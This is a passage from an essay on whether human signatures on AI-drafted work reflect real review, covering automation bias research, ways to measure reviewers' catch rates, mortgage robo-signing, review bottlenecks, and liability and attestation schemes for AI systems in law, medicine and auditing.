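Cigna replied that the system let it pay providers quickly and gave its doctors more time for complicated cases, according to PBS. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though the patient could still get the bill. Members sued in federal court in California, alleging that Cigna had broken a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, The Hospitalist reports. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

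Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' catch rate was effectively zero. The formula therefore gives the same error rate for signed denials as for the software's output. The figures don't show what that error rate was. If the list of acceptable pairs was sound, most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies. The doctors' signatures would still have been nominal attestations, because a patient reading the letter would think a doctor had considered the case.

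### Does having to answer for the work help?

The argument for signatures is that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. Most of the experiments above can't test this, because their participants couldn't be sued and didn't have to face a patient. Beck and colleagues came closest by offering half of their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no difference, but it was only £0.75 and most people had little hope of winning it.

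Older experiments are more encouraging. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with a fallible automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid than those who had nothing to justify.

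What people have to justify also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision tend to defend it, as several of the sanctioned lawyers did.

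A signatory usually answers for the outcome rather than the review, because nobody asks how they reviewed a document until it turns out to be wrong. This can discourage careful review. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues found that evaluators marked auditors down for investigating a suspicious figure if the investigation uncovered no misstatement, even when investigating was the right decision. If only 1% of AI drafts contain a serious error, a careful reviewer looks slow on every draft and finds nothing serious in 99 out of 100.

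However, judging people on their process is not always better than judging them on outcomes. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that people who had to justify their process did better on simple judgments, where each piece of evidence counts separately, but not on complex ones, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Checking quotations is a simple judgment in this sense, while deciding whether a brief's argument holds together is closer to a complex one.

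These results may not carry over to signing AI drafts. The International AI Safety Report says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors. To test this directly, researchers could give professionals the same AI drafts with the same hidden errors and randomly split the professionals into three equal groups. They would tell the first group that nobody will follow up, the second that they will have to answer for any errors, and the third that they will have to explain how they checked.

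### Measuring the catch rate

An institution that relies on signatures can estimate its reviewers' catch rate most directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 16 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 250 planted errors. The institution also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss, or it will send them to clients.

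Planted errors that are easier to find than real ones make reviewers look better than they are. A firm that tested its staff with swapped digits might report 82% and never learn about the 31%. It should use mistakes its AI tools have made, including ones that clients or opponents found after the work was signed. It should also plant them sparingly. Half of the cases in the physician trials contained an error, and reviewers who expect errors that often will look harder than those who expect one in a hundred drafts.

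Edit logs are easier to collect because the software already keeps them, but the edit rate depends on both the quality of the drafts and the quality of the review. If reviewers correct a serious error in 3% of drafts, the log can't show whether 3% were faulty and the reviewers caught every one, or 30% were faulty and they caught a tenth, leaving errors in 27% of the signed work. As with doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes, a low edit rate may just mean the drafts were good, while a high one may include changes that made a correct draft wrong.

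Review time is useful mainly for catching people who can't have read the document. The Cigna figures were enough to show that, as would a two-minute approval of a 40-page brief. Once a reviewer has spent long enough to have read the document, time is much weaker evidence of a real review. Beck's participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not. A statistical model that allowed for other differences found the slower participants somewhat more accurate, but that is no basis for judging one person's review. A document can also stay open on the screen while the reviewer is away.

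The last method is a blind second review, in which another person checks the same drafts without seeing the first reviewer's corrections. If the second reviewer finds 30 errors and the first had caught 24 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate appears to be 80%. This estimate is reliable only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, but 41 of these are the same, mostly easy ones. The first reviewer's apparent catch rate is therefore 41 out of 50, or 82%, when the true rate is 50%.

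The problem gets worse if both reviewers start from the same AI draft, since it can mislead them in the same way. As with radiologists, the second reviewer should form an opinion from the sources before reading the draft, at least on a random sample. *Trusting the Tool* lists forming an opinion first among the measures that reduce overreliance.

If the second reviewer is thorough, a sample of signed work also gives the error rate that readers care about most. Finding no errors in 100 signed documents would practically rule out the 9.1% in the table's second row. It would not reliably distinguish the other two rows, because a reviewer with a 2.2% error rate would pass this test about one time in nine, and even a reviewer with a 0.7% error rate would fail it about half the time.

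## When output outgrows the time for review

Reviewers can't catch errors in documents they have no time to read. Suppose an organisation has ten reviewers who can each review for six hours a day, for a total of 3,600 minutes. If the organisation produces 150 documents a day, each one gets 24 minutes. If AI tools raise output to 600 a day, each one gets six minutes.

Letting the documents queue only postpones the problem. If the reviewers keep spending 24 minutes on each document, the queue grows by 450 a day and reaches 9,000, or 60 days' work, after 20 working days. The organisation has five ways to deal with this, and can combine them.

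| Choice | What happens to a day's documents | What the signatures can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | 40 reviewers spend 24 minutes on each of the 600 | The same review as before |
| Limit output | The organisation produces only 150 | The same review as before |
| Review less of each | All 600 get six minutes | Only the checks that fit into six minutes |
| Review only some | 150 get 24 minutes and 450 go out unread | A full review of the 150 and none of the rest |
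| Sign without reviewing | All 600 go out unread | That the signer had authority to sign |

Whether to skim every document or fully review a quarter of them depends on how easy the errors are to spot and whether reviewers can predict where they are. Suppose 60 of the 600 documents contain a serious error, and a full review catches 80% of such errors. Fully reviewing 150 documents chosen at random would catch 12 on average. Spending six minutes on every document would catch more if it found over one in five of the errors. That should be easy for invented citations but much harder for gaps in the reasoning, which a reviewer may find only by reading the whole document. Reviewers who can predict which documents are risky should fully review those. If the riskiest quarter held half the errors, this would catch 24.

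### Robo-signing

After the housing market collapsed, American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and foreclose when borrowers default, also had more documents to sign than time to review them. In 23 states, foreclosure usually went through a court, and a judge could order it without a trial based on an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. Servicers needed huge numbers of affidavits, and several had employees sign them without that knowledge, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

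Jeffrey Stephan led a team of 14 that processed these documents at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. He testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month (Maine District Court, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). The lawyer questioning him said he had estimated 10,000 in an earlier case (Palm Beach County Circuit Court, *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009). Stephan didn't recall saying so, but when asked whether he had been signing about that many at the time, he replied, "I may have been." Over 21 eight-hour days, 10,000 documents a month is about one a minute. ABA Journal's figure is a minute and a half for each, but at that pace 10,000 documents would take 250 hours a month.

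Stephan compared the affidavit with GMAC's computer records, though he didn't know how the company entered payments or made sure they were accurate. But in *Foreclosed Justice*, his written testimony to Congress, Cox (2010) says that Stephan swore he had custody of the loan records when he didn't, and that the attached documents were accurate when he hadn't looked at them. A notary then certified that Stephan had sworn the statement in person, which he hadn't. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* describes a Chase employee who admitted having no personal knowledge of what she signed, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

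Thomas Cox, the lawyer who questioned Stephan in Maine, had retired from private practice and was defending homeowners as a volunteer. He sent the transcript to lawyers fighting GMAC in other states, and GMAC asked the court to stop and penalise him. The court refused and sanctioned GMAC instead. By then GMAC had halted evictions in 23 states.

GMAC had already been warned in 2006, when a Florida judge found that it had submitted false testimony of the same kind and ordered it to change its practices. GMAC's legal staff issued a policy directive, but according to Cox nobody followed it, and the employee who gave the false testimony later became Stephan's supervisor. GMAC had little to fear in most cases, because fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. Cox estimates that when his network of lawyers opposed a servicer's request for judgment without trial, judges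 refused the request more than 75% of the time.

GMAC called the problem a procedural error and said the affidavits' contents were accurate, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. Many of the affidavits probably were accurate, since most borrowers facing foreclosure had missed payments. But Cox cites a newspaper report that GMAC had started foreclosure three times on an Ohio mortgage that was not in default.

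In March 2012 the federal government and the states filed a $25 billion settlement with the five largest servicers. It required $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash, according to the Justice Department. Orrick's *Federal and State Officials File Settlement with Nation's Five Largest Mortgage Servicers* (2012) explains that sworn statements had to rest on the signer's personal knowledge, and that servicers had to set minimum standards for qualifications and training. Montana Department of Justice's *Summary of AG Settlement* (2012) adds that the settlement banned incentive pay based on volume. The servicers also had to employ enough people and give them reasonable time to verify what they signed. This was perhaps the most useful term, because signers had always been required to have personal knowledge and Stephan could not have acquired it in a minute.

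### A company that doubled its output

The best current measurements come from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted after review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

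Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
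| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful reviews, with quick approvals and software handling the extra work.

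Approving a pull request without comment isn't necessarily careless, just as lightly editing a clinical note isn't. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

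Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. When accounts that submit changes in bulk were excluded, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. But by June 2026 their comments per line of code had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% for changes known to involve AI. For the bulk accounts, the share of changes with any human review fell from about half to below 30%. Comments per line may have fallen partly because the code had fewer problems, but that wouldn't explain why people reviewed a smaller share of the bulk accounts' changes.

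AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. If each of the 600 documents also needed 20% more attention, a reviewer would need six minutes to check what would otherwise take five.

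Kernel maintainers report similar pressure, and mathematicians may soon face worse. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, more than human referees can read in any reasonable time, according to Eigner and colleagues. The ten proofs OpenAI announced in August had drawn 18 human reports after nearly four weeks. At the same rate per paper, the October release would need about 1,300 reports. About 42% of the main results have Lean translations, so their referees could concentrate on whether the translation is faithful.

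### When errors become rare

More review time would not fully solve the problem, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

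The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases showed cancer.

One cause is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They also need stronger evidence before saying that something is wrong. This is partly reasonable, because a doubtful shadow is more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare. Telling reviewers to be more careful therefore probably won't help much.

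Suppose the same miss rates applied to AI drafts. If 60 of 600 drafts were faulty, reviewers would miss about ten. If a better model produced only six faulty drafts in 600, they would miss about two, so readers would be safer even though reviewers missed a larger share of the faulty drafts. But if easier drafting raised output to 6,000 at the same fault rate, 60 drafts would be faulty and reviewers would miss 18. These rates come from searching images, so they may not carry over exactly to reading a contract.

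Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their catch rate. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and feedback was given. Airport security software similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A firm that plants errors to keep reviewers alert may need more of them than one that only measures its catch rate.

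### Can the signer say no?

Cox blames the people who signed, their employers and their lawyers, and doesn't question the rule that required a signature. He represented banks in the foreclosures of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and says he presented affidavits only when he believed evidence supported them. By his account, servicers later filed dishonest affidavits because honest ones cost more. If he is right, a signature still means something, because a signer who runs out of time can slow down or refuse, and one who signs anyway can be punished.

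The foreclosure cases partly support this. Stephan's name gave Cox someone to question under oath, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* says that employees' sworn statements helped prompt the government investigations. But the 2006 penalty changed nothing, and the investigations came only after years of false affidavits. Refusal wasn't a realistic safeguard either, because if Stephan had insisted on reading every file, GMAC could have given the work to someone else. A law firm partner has more power to refuse, but may have promised the client a lower fee because AI would do the drafting.

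Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then legitimise faulty systems by letting agencies point to the person in charge without fixing the algorithm. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

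Robo-signing fits Green's argument well. The affidavit let a judge order a foreclosure without a trial because somebody had supposedly checked the loan, so a false signature was worse than an obviously missing one. Cigna's doctors, who rejected claims in 1.2 seconds, gave the insurer the same kind of cover. But Green's pessimism about human ability goes too far for some work in other professions. People caught most of the simple mistakes in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and AI support helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers. He still seems right to demand evidence before use, even where the oversight turns out to work.

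In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource becomes "verification bandwidth", the human capacity to check work and take responsibility for it. The cost of automation falls quickly, but the cost of verification depends on people's limited time and experience. A company can then profit from releasing unverified work if others bear most of the harm, as homeowners did.

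This is a theoretical model, and the software company's experience supports only part of it. Output did grow about twice as fast as the pool of reviewers, but the company let software do much of the reviewing, and the available measures of quality did not decline. Human attention was less scarce than the theory implies if the software was finding most of the errors. If it was missing them, the shortage was real but hidden. The company's figures don't show which was the case.

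Despite their differences, Cox and Green would both object to a signature from someone who had a minute to read the file, and a client could ask how many documents the signatory signs in a day before relying on the signature. Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing whether people understand the work instead, though nobody has tried this yet. Independent auditors would pick pieces of AI-assisted research at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people couldn't adequately explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they couldn't explain 5% of it, the same chance would require 90 audits.

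### Sharing the review with AI

AI can save reviewers time by doing mechanical checks, such as finding every cited case and comparing quotations. If those checks normally take ten of the 24 minutes, a reviewer who can rely on AI for them needs only 14, and the ten reviewers can handle 257 documents a day instead of 150. That is a large gain, but 257 is still less than half of 600.

An AI reviewer can also choose which documents people read. Suppose it flags 150 of the 600, and these include 45 of the 60 faulty ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of the faulty documents they read would then catch 36, compared with 12 if the 150 were chosen at random. Because 30% of the flagged documents are faulty, the reviewers are also less prone to the low-prevalence effect. The other 15 faulty documents would go out unread.

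The benefit disappears if the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the drafter. If it flagged only 15 of the 60 faulty documents, choosing 150 at random would work just as well. The two may share blind spots because they are the same model or because they learned the same mistake from similar training data. A reviewer that sees the drafter's explanation can also repeat the drafter's misreading. Eigner and colleagues therefore want every checking tool to start from the original claim, never from another tool's version of it. They also suggest changing one fact at a time and running the check again. If an AI reviewer still approves a lease summary after someone changes the end date, it wasn't checking the date.

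People should also review a random sample of the unflagged documents. Reviewing fifteen a day would take 360 minutes, a full working day for one reviewer in ten. Over 20 days, this would cover 300 documents. In the example, about ten of these would be faulty, and the reviewers would probably find eight. If they found many more, the organisation would know to stop relying on the flags.

Dougherty and Kiesler warn of a research system in which AI writes the papers and AI reviews them. In their account, each person saves time and acts sensibly, but the result is "wholesale empty". That phrase is too strong if the AI reviewers find real errors, as a citation checker does. It is fair where a human reviewer signs the AI's assessment of whether a paper matters, because the editor asked for the reviewer's own judgment.

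### Where the next signers will come from

Law partners learned to judge briefs partly by writing bad ones and having somebody correct them. Junior auditors learned similarly by tracing invoices, and junior doctors by writing up visits. If AI does this work, firms save money now but may later have nobody who can recognise a bad draft. Catalini and his co-authors call this the "missing junior loop". An individual firm has little reason to prevent it, because the firm pays for the training and a competitor may hire the trained person.

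Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can hinder learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't finish significantly faster. But some ways of using AI, such as asking it to explain ideas, did little harm. The experiment covered a short task, so it doesn't show how using AI affects a lawyer over ten years.

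Experienced people may lose skill too. Bara argues that checking AI output takes the expertise that people lose when they stop doing the work, and that their ability to catch errors may decline without anyone noticing. He gives no measurements of this for office work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, offers some support in a statement quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. He says human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

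Juniors would get better practice from the daily sample of unflagged documents than from drafting everything by hand. Hand-drafting would waste time on work that AI does well, and some of the routine work juniors used to do taught them little. For a few documents in the sample, a junior could read the original sources and note what the document should contain before seeing the AI's draft, then compare those notes with the draft alongside a senior reviewer. The senior would have to explain any errors the junior missed, which takes time the team is already short of. If each discussion took 12 minutes, five a day would take an hour, enough for two and a half full reviews.

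## Vouching for the process, and paying when it fails

An institution that can't review every document can instead vouch for the system that produces them. It tests the system, states its limits, monitors the results and accepts liability when an output is wrong. Drug makers already work like this. Testing a tablet destroys it, so patients rely on the maker's control of the factory and on tests of a few tablets from each batch.

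Such an attestation is useful only if it is specific. For example, a firm that sells AI-written lease summaries without anyone reading them first would have to state six things.

| Item | What the firm might state |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 of the system summarises office leases in English of up to 80 pages |
| Tested error rate | 8 of 1,000 test summaries had a wrong date or sum, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 1.6% |
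| Escalation | A solicitor handles any lease with handwritten changes or missing pages |
| Monitoring | A solicitor checks 50 random summaries a month against the leases |
| Authority to stop | The head of property suspends the system if two of the 50 are wrong |
| Who pays | The firm covers a client's loss from a wrong date or sum, up to £2 million per lease |

If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the monthly check would have a 72% chance of triggering a suspension. At the original 0.8%, it would trigger a false alarm in about 6% of months, which is tolerable. But a firm that produces 2,000 summaries a month would already have sent out about 100 faulty ones in the first month after the update.

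The promise to pay gives the firm a reason to care about the error rate. At 0.8%, 16 of the 2,000 summaries are wrong. If one in 20 of those costs a client £50,000, the firm pays £40,000 a month on average. Having a person review every summary would cost £60,000, at £30 each, and catching 80% of the errors would save the firm £32,000 in claims. The firm would sensibly skip the review and pay the claims. This may suit the clients too, as long as they can trace their losses to the summary. If half of the clients who lose money never find out why, the firm pays only £20,000 and has less reason to improve the system.

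### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and, in the SRA's words, "for anything that goes wrong". The regulator promised closer oversight at launch but announced no requirement for a solicitor to read every letter.

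Much of the protection comes from the narrow scope. Garfield can't propose case law, so it has little opportunity to invent a citation. It gives no advice on the merits of a claim, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. It also takes each step only with the client's approval. That safeguard is limited, because a plumber owed £4,000 can confirm the amount but probably can't judge whether the claim form is legally sound.

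Garfield must also carry insurance, which for a limited company means at least £3 million of cover per claim. That is ample for one lost debt, but if the insurer could treat a repeated error as a single claim, 300 lost debts of £10,000 each would use up the minimum cover. Neither the regulator nor Garfield seems to have published an error rate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah an AI system may eventually renew prescriptions before any clinician has looked at them. Doctronic, an AI health company, launched the service in January 2026 under a 12-month agreement, signed in October 2025, in which the state waives some licensing rules. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 drugs, and excludes controlled substances and new prescriptions. The AI asks about side effects and other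 medicines, and sends complicated cases to a physician.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. This figure is higher because the second review gave the AI another chance at approval. Both figures depend on the information the AI had gathered, so they can't show how often it failed to learn something important. In May, the Utah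 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing health record.

Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, sets one. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla can move to lighter review only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who must not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% agreement figure would fall below that threshold and its 97% figure would meet it, so an attestation has to define agreement before the results come in.

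Small pilots can also easily miss rare dangers. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing one in the first 250 patients. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients needed a hard stop and the app had a 10% chance of missing each one, it would still have a 35% chance of catching all ten. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents with Doctronic but no robust evidence of benefits either.

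Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This was true, but it didn't answer the worry about the later phases. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

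Utah vouches for very little. The agreement says it is not an endorsement, and Doctronic must protect the state offices involved from claims. Patients can still sue Doctronic. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had malpractice insurance holding the AI to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. The agreement's list of obligations requires adequate "financial resources" but doesn't mention insurance.

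One odd term is that Utah will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal was "being the named prescriber". Such a signature is a nominal attestation that the state permits. It misleads fewer people than most, because pharmacists are told that the renewal came from an AI system. The waiver covers only state discipline, so an injured patient might still sue the doctor.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

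ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. A radiologist reads the rest. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on 1,529 past X-rays from four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had caught about 72%.

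However, ChestLink cleared only 130 X-rays, and ten of these were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.1%, but a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared would be more concerned that about one in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal. That rate is high because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. In a clinic where only 5% were, about one in 600 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. The attestation therefore has to specify the patients as well as the software. It would also have to claim only a modest benefit, since clearing 130 X-rays spares radiologists less than a tenth of their reading.

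### Certifying an audit firm

QC 1000, a standard from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, adds a firm's attestation to the partner's signature. An audit firm must design a system for controlling the quality of its audits, evaluate it every year and report to the regulator. Under the version adopted in 2024, the firm's chief executive and the person who runs the system certify the report.

There are no results yet. The PCAOB postponed the standard until 15 December 2026 and then amended it in September. According to the PCAOB, the changes let firms choose the date of their annual evaluation and keep records for five years instead of seven. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November without moving the start date.

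The regulator's chair also wants inspectors to focus less on individual audit files and more on firms' systems, Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This could reveal why a firm keeps making the same mistake. But inspectors need the files to tell whether a system works, because a firm like BF Borgers can keep perfect records of reviews that never happened.

| Example | Who answers for the work | Published results | Who can stop it |
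|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield.Law | Named solicitors and the firm | None | The firm or the SRA |
| Doctronic | Doctronic, and perhaps the named doctor | Physicians agreed with 91% of renewals at first review | Doctronic or the state, at any time and for any reason |
| ChestLink | The manufacturer and the hospital | Missed 0.9% of abnormal X-rays in the Danish test | The hospital or European regulators |
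| QC 1000 | The audit firm, alongside the partner who signs | None yet | The firm, the PCAOB or the SEC |

### Who pays for one wrong report

Suppose a radiologist in the United States signs an AI-drafted report that overlooks a lung tumour, and the delay in treatment costs the patient $1.6 million.

| Party | Why they might pay | What may prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have corrected the draft | The patient has to prove this, and that the delay caused the harm |
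| Employer | Employers usually answer for their employees' negligence | Many radiologists are contractors |
| Vendor | The software was defective | The vendor will blame the radiologist, and its contract may cap what the hospital can recover |
| Insurer | It covers the radiologist or the hospital | The policy has a limit and may exclude AI |
| Patient | Nobody else has paid | Only the patient's own insurance |

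Suppose a court finds the radiologist negligent and awards the patient $1.6 million. If the malpractice policy covers $1 million, the insurer pays that and the hospital pays the other $600,000. The hospital can try to recover from the vendor, but if the contract caps liability at a year's fees, it will get back at most $60,000. If the policy excludes AI, the hospital pays $1.54 million after that recovery. If the policy pays but the radiologist was a contractor with no other money, the patient could lose the remaining $600,000.

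The patient may get nothing if the radiologist was careful, because missing something that a competent colleague could also have missed isn't negligence. An institution could cover such cases by promising to pay for wrong outputs regardless of fault, but none of the four examples clearly makes that promise. Utah's statute lets these agreements include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*, but the Doctronic agreement leaves patients with the remedies the law already gives them.

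Vendors' standard terms make users responsible for checking AI output. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users to check outputs for accuracy and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. Its usage policies required a licensed professional's involvement in tailored legal or medical advice. These terms bind the customer but usually not an injured patient, who never agreed to them. New European rules for products sold from December 2026 treat software as a product whose maker can't disclaim liability for injuries. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a bad brief.

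### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and its makers, even if the people blamed had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, had to work out what was wrong. Many accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes.

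In a more ambiguous case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent. Vasquez could have watched the road, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that seldom needed her to intervene.

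Signatories vary in the same way. A lawyer who doesn't look up a citation is not in a moral crumple zone, because the check takes minutes. A doctor whose name is on a Nolla prescription that the AI sent without review is much closer to being in one.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Professionals are more exposed to this one because it was written for professional liability policies, among others. A signatory whose policy includes it could lose cover because a colleague had used a chatbot for the first draft.

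The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers were particularly afraid of one faulty model causing thousands of claims at once. A careless radiologist can harm only their own patients, but a bad update could affect every hospital that uses the software.

Other insurers have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla started selling a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. According to the Financial Times, it might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but an error alone would not be enough. The insurer therefore needs much of what the lease firm's client needs, including a tested error rate and continued monitoring. The policy protects the company using the AI, so an injured customer benefits only if that company has to pay them.

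### Signer, employer or vendor?

One argument for keeping liability on the individual is that only the clinician who was in the room can supply a symptom the draft left out. Another is that a signatory who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse bad work, whereas a company may treat damages as a running cost. GMAC, for example, kept filing false affidavits after a judge had penalised it.

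Employers and vendors have more control over the number of errors than an individual does, and can usually pay more. A vendor has little financial reason to improve its model if the users pay for the damage. However, a vendor that had to pay for every error in a brief or a diagnosis might raise its prices sharply or refuse to serve lawyers and doctors. Some start-ups also have less money than the hospitals that buy from them.

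The argument about incentives is weak for a clinician who cannot inspect the scribe's test results and whose hospital books a patient every ten minutes. If she refuses to sign, the hospital may replace her with someone who will. The argument about knowledge still holds, because she knows what the patient said.

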